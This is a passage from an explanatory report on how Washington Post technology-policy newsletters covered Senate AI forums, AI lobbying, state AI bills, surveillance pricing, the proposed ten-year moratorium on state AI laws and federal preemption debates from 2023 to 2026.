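Outside groups worried mostly about who had been left out. Early reports of the guest list named no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers. The Post then reported that Schumer had also invited several advocates and scientists. More than 70 artists who used generative AI wrote to ask for a voice, according to Axios (2023). In Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, West said there was considerable skepticism about whether the forum adequately represented the public's concerns.

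Schumer replied that the group was "balanced and diverse" and included ethicists, unions, civil rights groups and academics. After the meeting he said the guests had spoken to each other "unvarnished" and that most of the Senate had left knowing much more about AI. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but told reporters she had learned a lot. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that the closed doors kept out senators looking for a television moment and that about 80 congressional staff members were taking notes.

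Capps's argument is a reasonable defense of keeping out cameras. It is a much weaker defense of stopping senators from asking questions, because they had little reason to perform without cameras. Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public, according to Axios (2023), but the whole series stayed private.

### The roadmap

On 29 November Schumer was still promising legislation in "months, not days, not years." A week later, after the last forums, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He thought the committees should now step in.

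The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024. Klar and Shapero (2024) wrote in The Hill's newsletter that the roadmap seemed to avoid calling for new laws to regulate AI. Its priorities included enforcing existing laws and encouraging committees to work on new ones. Schumer said the group had found areas of bipartisan consensus and that the committees would now develop legislation "with urgency and humility."

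After nine forums, the work went back to the committees, where Thune had said it was already under way. He and five other senators had taken the ordinary route in November 2023 by introducing a bill to require risk assessments for the most critical AI systems. The forums may have helped the committees. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, had said in September that the first forum was speeding up her panel's work by gathering so much advice.

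Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law in 2024 or 2025. In March 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, still hoped to get a bill to the president that year, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Shapero and Nazzaro (2026) reported that the sponsors of a House framework were calling their text a discussion draft in June.

### What lobbying records show

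Companies had many ways to influence Congress besides the forums. On 14 November 2023, between the sixth and seventh forums, Google published its "AI Opportunity Agenda." Walker (2023), in *An opportunity agenda for AI*, presented it as a set of concrete recommendations for governments. In *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, Google acknowledged the "strong focus" on AI's risks but saw an urgent need for work on its benefits, and its first recommendation was to invest in infrastructure and innovation. Lima had reported in June that some industry leaders similarly thought lawmakers were focusing too narrowly on threats.

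The Post published an analysis of Google's agenda that month. Patlan and Lau (2023) recommended it in *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* but did not say whether it came from the newsletter.

The public can see most lobbying only through the reports that lobbyists file with Congress, which name the lobbyists and their clients. Filers choose a broad category such as taxes or defense and describe the specific subjects in their own words, so researchers find AI lobbying by searching the descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence."

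The method misses vague entries, such as "energy infrastructure" for work on data centers, and gives a person who mentions AI once among many subjects the same weight as someone who works only on AI. Counting lobbyists also doesn't show what they asked for. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, found that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, but the share that went to AI is unknown.

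Lobbying reports can miss much of a company's campaign to influence policy, as they did with OpenAI's. Patlan and Lau note that the company disclosed its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, on the day its board dismissed Altman. By then he had testified before the Senate and attended the first forum, and Zakrzewski and Lima had been covering the campaign since May.

In *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, and Amazon had 48. AI developers were still increasing their lobbying in April 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*.

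Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues that this surge "effectively throttled" federal rules. Its figures show that lobbying grew while Congress failed to act, but they can't show how much the lobbying contributed to that failure. Congress also passed no comprehensive law on data privacy, social media or competition among technology companies from 2020 to 2022, when lobbying on AI was flat.

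## State AI bills, the change of name and the later newsletter, 2024 to 2026

State legislatures moved faster on AI than Congress did. In 2024, legislatures in 46 states passed 238 technology policy bills, 163 percent more than the year before, according to *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), a report by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Republicans in Congress then tried to override the states' AI laws. The newsletter covered that fight under a new name, and by March 2026 the Post was also publishing a separate newsletter on AI policy for professionals.

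### A second writer and a new name

Will Oremus became the newsletter's co-writer while it was still called Tech 202, according to an undated item from Talking Biz News. He had joined the Post in 2021 after covering technology for Slate and Medium's OneZero, and had worked with Zakrzewski and Lima on a report about Altman's 2023 Senate hearing. The newsletter was called Tech Brief by February 2025, so Oremus must have started before then. The new name dropped the area code it had shared with the Post's other newsletters, but the newsletter still covered technology policy.

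Lima-Strong's last edition appeared on 12 February 2025. A social media post shared by Yun-Hee Kim, the Post's technology editor, described it as a reflection on important "meta-stories" that American coverage of technology policy tends to overlook. The post did not list them, so it is unclear whether AI was among them. Tech Policy Press, the site that had tracked Schumer's forums, hired him as associate editor, according to Roush's *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press* (2025). He later became a senior editor there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cristiano Lima-Strong*.

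### State bills and surveillance pricing

Few editions from 2024 are publicly available, so it is hard to judge how the newsletter covered that year's biggest state AI bills. The most important was Colorado's, which the legislature passed on 8 May 2024 and Governor Jared Polis signed that month. It included transparency and testing requirements, according to EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024). The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, had complained of a "rushed" process that gave the industry little chance to test the bill.

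Broad AI bills in California and Connecticut failed in 2024. Connecticut's bill closely resembled Colorado's because their sponsors had worked together. It passed the state Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and the same thing happened to another bill in 2025. Connecticut lawmakers sent Lamont a broad bill in May 2026, after votes of 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026).

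A February 2025 edition covered surveillance pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same item based on their personal information. Slashdot's *Will Consumer Data Collection Lead to Algorithm-Adjusted 'Surveillance Pricing'?* reposted long passages from it. The controversy grew out of reports that Kroger, the largest American supermarket chain, was considering facial recognition in its stores, where it already used digital price tags. Kroger told the newsletter that it did not use facial recognition to help set prices. The denial covered only facial recognition, and a store can also learn about its customers from their shopping history.

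Democrats had introduced bills to ban the practice in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois. California's would have prohibited a "customized price" based on information gathered with "electronic surveillance technology," according to Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Advance Surveillance Pricing Regulations*. The bill made exceptions for differences in the cost of serving customers and for certain discounts, including those from loyalty programs.

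The other three bills also banned "surveillance wages." Slashdot's summary defines these as wages that depend on how much data an employee collects, which is probably a mistake for data employers collect about workers.

The newsletter quoted Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, as saying that both practices "disrupt fundamental ideals of fairness." She had helped produce a new report on the subject with other consumer advocates. The report cited Federal Trade Commission findings that companies were developing and marketing surveillance pricing tools for grocery stores and many other retailers. The advocates asked readers to imagine a supermarket charging two shoppers different prices for milk. The findings were good evidence that the tools existed, but much weaker evidence that supermarkets were using them in this way.

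All four bills failed amid opposition from technology and retail lobbyists, according to the law firm King & Spalding. California's bill passed the Assembly but never reached the governor. The idea did much better the next year. Kiowa County Press' *Why surveillance pricing bans are suddenly gaining traction this year* reported in May 2026 that about half the states were considering bills on individualized pricing. Maryland had banned the use of personal data to price groceries, and lawmakers in Colorado and Connecticut had also passed bans. Maryland's law covers food retailers and delivery services, and some critics considered it too weak to matter, according to Gizmodo's *Maryland Just Banned Surveillance Pricing on Groceries. Critics Say It's Basically Toothless*. The newsletter had covered the issue more than a year before these bans passed.

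### The ten-year freeze on state laws

In May 2025 Oremus devoted an edition to a provision in a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The edition appeared on the day a House committee was due to debate and amend the bill. Promoting it on social media, Oremus wrote that Republicans had "slipped" the provision into the bill and that consumer advocates and Democrats were furious.

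"Slipped" was a fair description of the timing, since the committee had released the text on a Sunday night, but the idea had been public for a year. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he had suggested it in a 2024 paper. He modeled it on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

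Republicans had put the freeze in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes to overcome opposition. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of these bills. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the freeze to federal spending by making broadband grants depend on whether states were pursuing AI regulation. The revised text also called the freeze a "temporary pause," as Axios reported in *AI moratorium rebranded "temporary pause"* (2025).

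The Senate's parliamentarian accepted these changes, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. According to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), state attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators had argued that the provision weakened consumer protection and infringed on states' authority.

### The Post's agreement with OpenAI

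By the time Oremus's edition appeared, the Post had a commercial agreement with OpenAI, one of the companies that state AI laws could affect. OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that ChatGPT would show summaries and quotations from Post articles, with links to the originals. Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

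The announcement did not mention training AI models on the Post's work. Digiday's *The evolution of AI content licensing deals* observed that publishers' newer agreements with OpenAI were less likely than earlier ones to mention training data explicitly. More than 20 publishers had signed agreements with the company, so the Post was not unusual in having one.

Readers had good reason to want to know about the agreement. Altman testified to the Senate the following month, and Oremus covered the hearing in social media posts. The newsletter had disclosed Bezos's ownership in items about Amazon, and by the same principle, items about OpenAI would need a note about the agreement. The agreement isn't evidence that the newsletter favored OpenAI, and Oremus's summary of the freeze included the reaction of the freeze's opponents.

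### From Tech Brief to AI & Tech Brief

*Will Oremus*, a page in Prowly's media database, still listed Tech Brief's sign-up page among his articles from late 2025. It is unclear when the newsletter stopped, or whether the Post formally closed it. In early February 2026 the Post laid off roughly a third of its staff, including Tatum Hunter, who covered the internet, according to Roush's *Hunter, covering tech and the internet, departing Washington Post* (2026). Oremus left soon afterward, and on 30 March Roush reported in *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech* (2026) that Oremus was joining that magazine.

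Three weeks after the layoffs, WP Intelligence, the Post's subscription service for professionals, hired Benjamin Guggenheim to write AI & Tech Brief, a newsletter on AI and technology policy. He came from Politico, where he had covered Congress and taxes (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter*).

Despite its name, AI & Tech Brief is best understood as a new product. WP Intelligence operates independently of the Post's newsroom, which had produced Tech Brief, and makes its money differently. Asymmetrix reported in *Leading publisher loses $77m and develops an intelligence product* that WP Intelligence began in the third quarter of 2025 and sold research, briefings and private events to organizations. Unnamed industry sources put the average contract at about $15,000 a year, with some clients paying more than $100,000. Those prices are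 for the whole service. The newsletter invited non-subscribers to sign up without mentioning a price, so some readers may have paid much less or nothing.

The newsletter's intended readers had changed less than its business model. Zakrzewski's version was also for people who made technology policy or lobbied on it, but the Post had hoped they would buy ordinary digital subscriptions. WP Intelligence sells to their employers, some of which may be companies the newsletter covers.

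### Liccardo's expert body

In a March 2026 edition, Guggenheim interviewed Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley. Liccardo thought Congress was incapable of meaningful AI regulation. He joked that "we should get around to it in the next couple decades," citing the stalled efforts to reform Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.

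Liccardo was circulating a draft bill to let an independent body of experts, appointed by both parties, set AI standards without further votes in Congress. He wanted to begin with subjects handled by the House Financial Services Committee, on which he sat:

1. Experts, including some from industry, would help set standards for the use of AI in housing, insurance and banking.
2. Courts could use the standards to decide whether a company had been negligent or was liable for harm to a consumer.
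3. A company that showed it had followed the experts' best practices could earn protection from state AI laws.

Liccardo's body would have had more power than the Lieu-Buck commission of 2023, which would only have advised Congress. The body's standards could determine the outcome of lawsuits and excuse companies from state rules. This would solve the problem of congressional delay but make the choice of experts extremely important. If the industry had too much influence over the standards, companies could escape stricter state laws by following rules they had largely written themselves. Hawley had raised a similar objection to an AI agency in 2023.

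The edition also quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who argued that AI had outgrown privacy law. Kaplan wrote that tools such as the company's Claude models could assemble and analyze personal data on an unprecedented scale, in ways that might violate people's rights while appearing to comply with older laws. His statement came from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, which had labeled the company a "supply chain risk." Guggenheim identified the lawsuit, so readers could see that Kaplan was arguing for one side in it.

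### Cantwell's statement

AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (27 March 2026) opened with an exclusive. Soon after the White House released a framework for national AI legislation, Maria Cantwell, by then the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told the newsletter she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works." Guggenheim called this the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible.

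He explained that Cantwell's view mattered because Republicans could pass a bill in the House on their own but would need at least seven Democrats in the Senate. She had also been the lead Democratic negotiator when Republicans tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws. He cautioned that she had not endorsed any of the framework's provisions, that House Democratic leaders were skeptical and that little time remained before the midterm elections.

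Cantwell's quoted statement was even more noncommittal. It did not mention state laws, and a federal standard would not have to replace them, because Congress could set a minimum and let states go further.

Much of the item identified the people who would negotiate. Guggenheim named Cantwell's senior policy director, two House Republican policy aides and the official leading the White House's talks on AI, which is valuable information for a lobbyist looking for the right person to call. The edition also listed Lieu among the Democrats whose support would matter, and Lieu's office posted the full text on his official website.

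A second item, on chip smuggling, had original reporting but a weaker conclusion. Prosecutors had charged three people with trying to smuggle advanced chips to China. According to unnamed people familiar with the investigation, Nvidia became suspicious of a $170 million server order in 2023 because it had never heard of the middleman and could not verify the supposed buyer in Thailand. Nvidia later helped stop a second attempt.

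Guggenheim wrote that the case showed Nvidia had trained its staff to investigate such deals well. But one case in which the company caught the alleged smugglers doesn't show how often others got past it. The story was also useful to Nvidia because a House committee had just approved a bill that would require chipmakers to report diverted chips and verify where their products were. Guggenheim expected the industry to respond by citing its own checks.

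### The case for and against preemption

Supporters of preemption mainly object to a "patchwork" of state laws. An AI company usually offers the same model across the country, so it may have to satisfy many sets of rules or follow the strictest one everywhere. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones. Thierer thought the ten-year freeze would prevent a patchwork, and Guggenheim used the same word for the laws that Liccardo's proposal would exempt careful companies from.

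The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* disputes how serious the problem is. Of the 276 enacted state laws it examined, only 33 regulated AI developers or the organizations that use their systems, and those came from 12 states. The think tank accepted that a narrow federal override could be useful, but said technology lobbyists had sought the broadest one possible.

These figures are good evidence against claims that companies face more than a thousand AI laws, but even one law in a large state can affect a company's product nationwide. Legislators copied from one another, and the resulting similarity of the Colorado and Connecticut bills is some reason to think that state rules would conflict less than companies feared.

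Opponents also say that states are protecting people while Congress does nothing. James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's AI bills, compared state AI laws to a neighborhood watch that stops AI from treating people unfairly when they seek jobs, loans or government services (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws*, 2025). The Washington Post opinion article *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating* conceded that state regulation was imperfect but argued that it had protected consumers where the federal government had failed to.

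This argument was strongest against the 2025 freeze, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It is weaker against a framework with serious federal protections, and Cantwell's statement did not rule out such a deal. The parties would still have to agree on how strong the federal rules should be and which state laws they would displace. In June 2026 the House framework was still a discussion draft.
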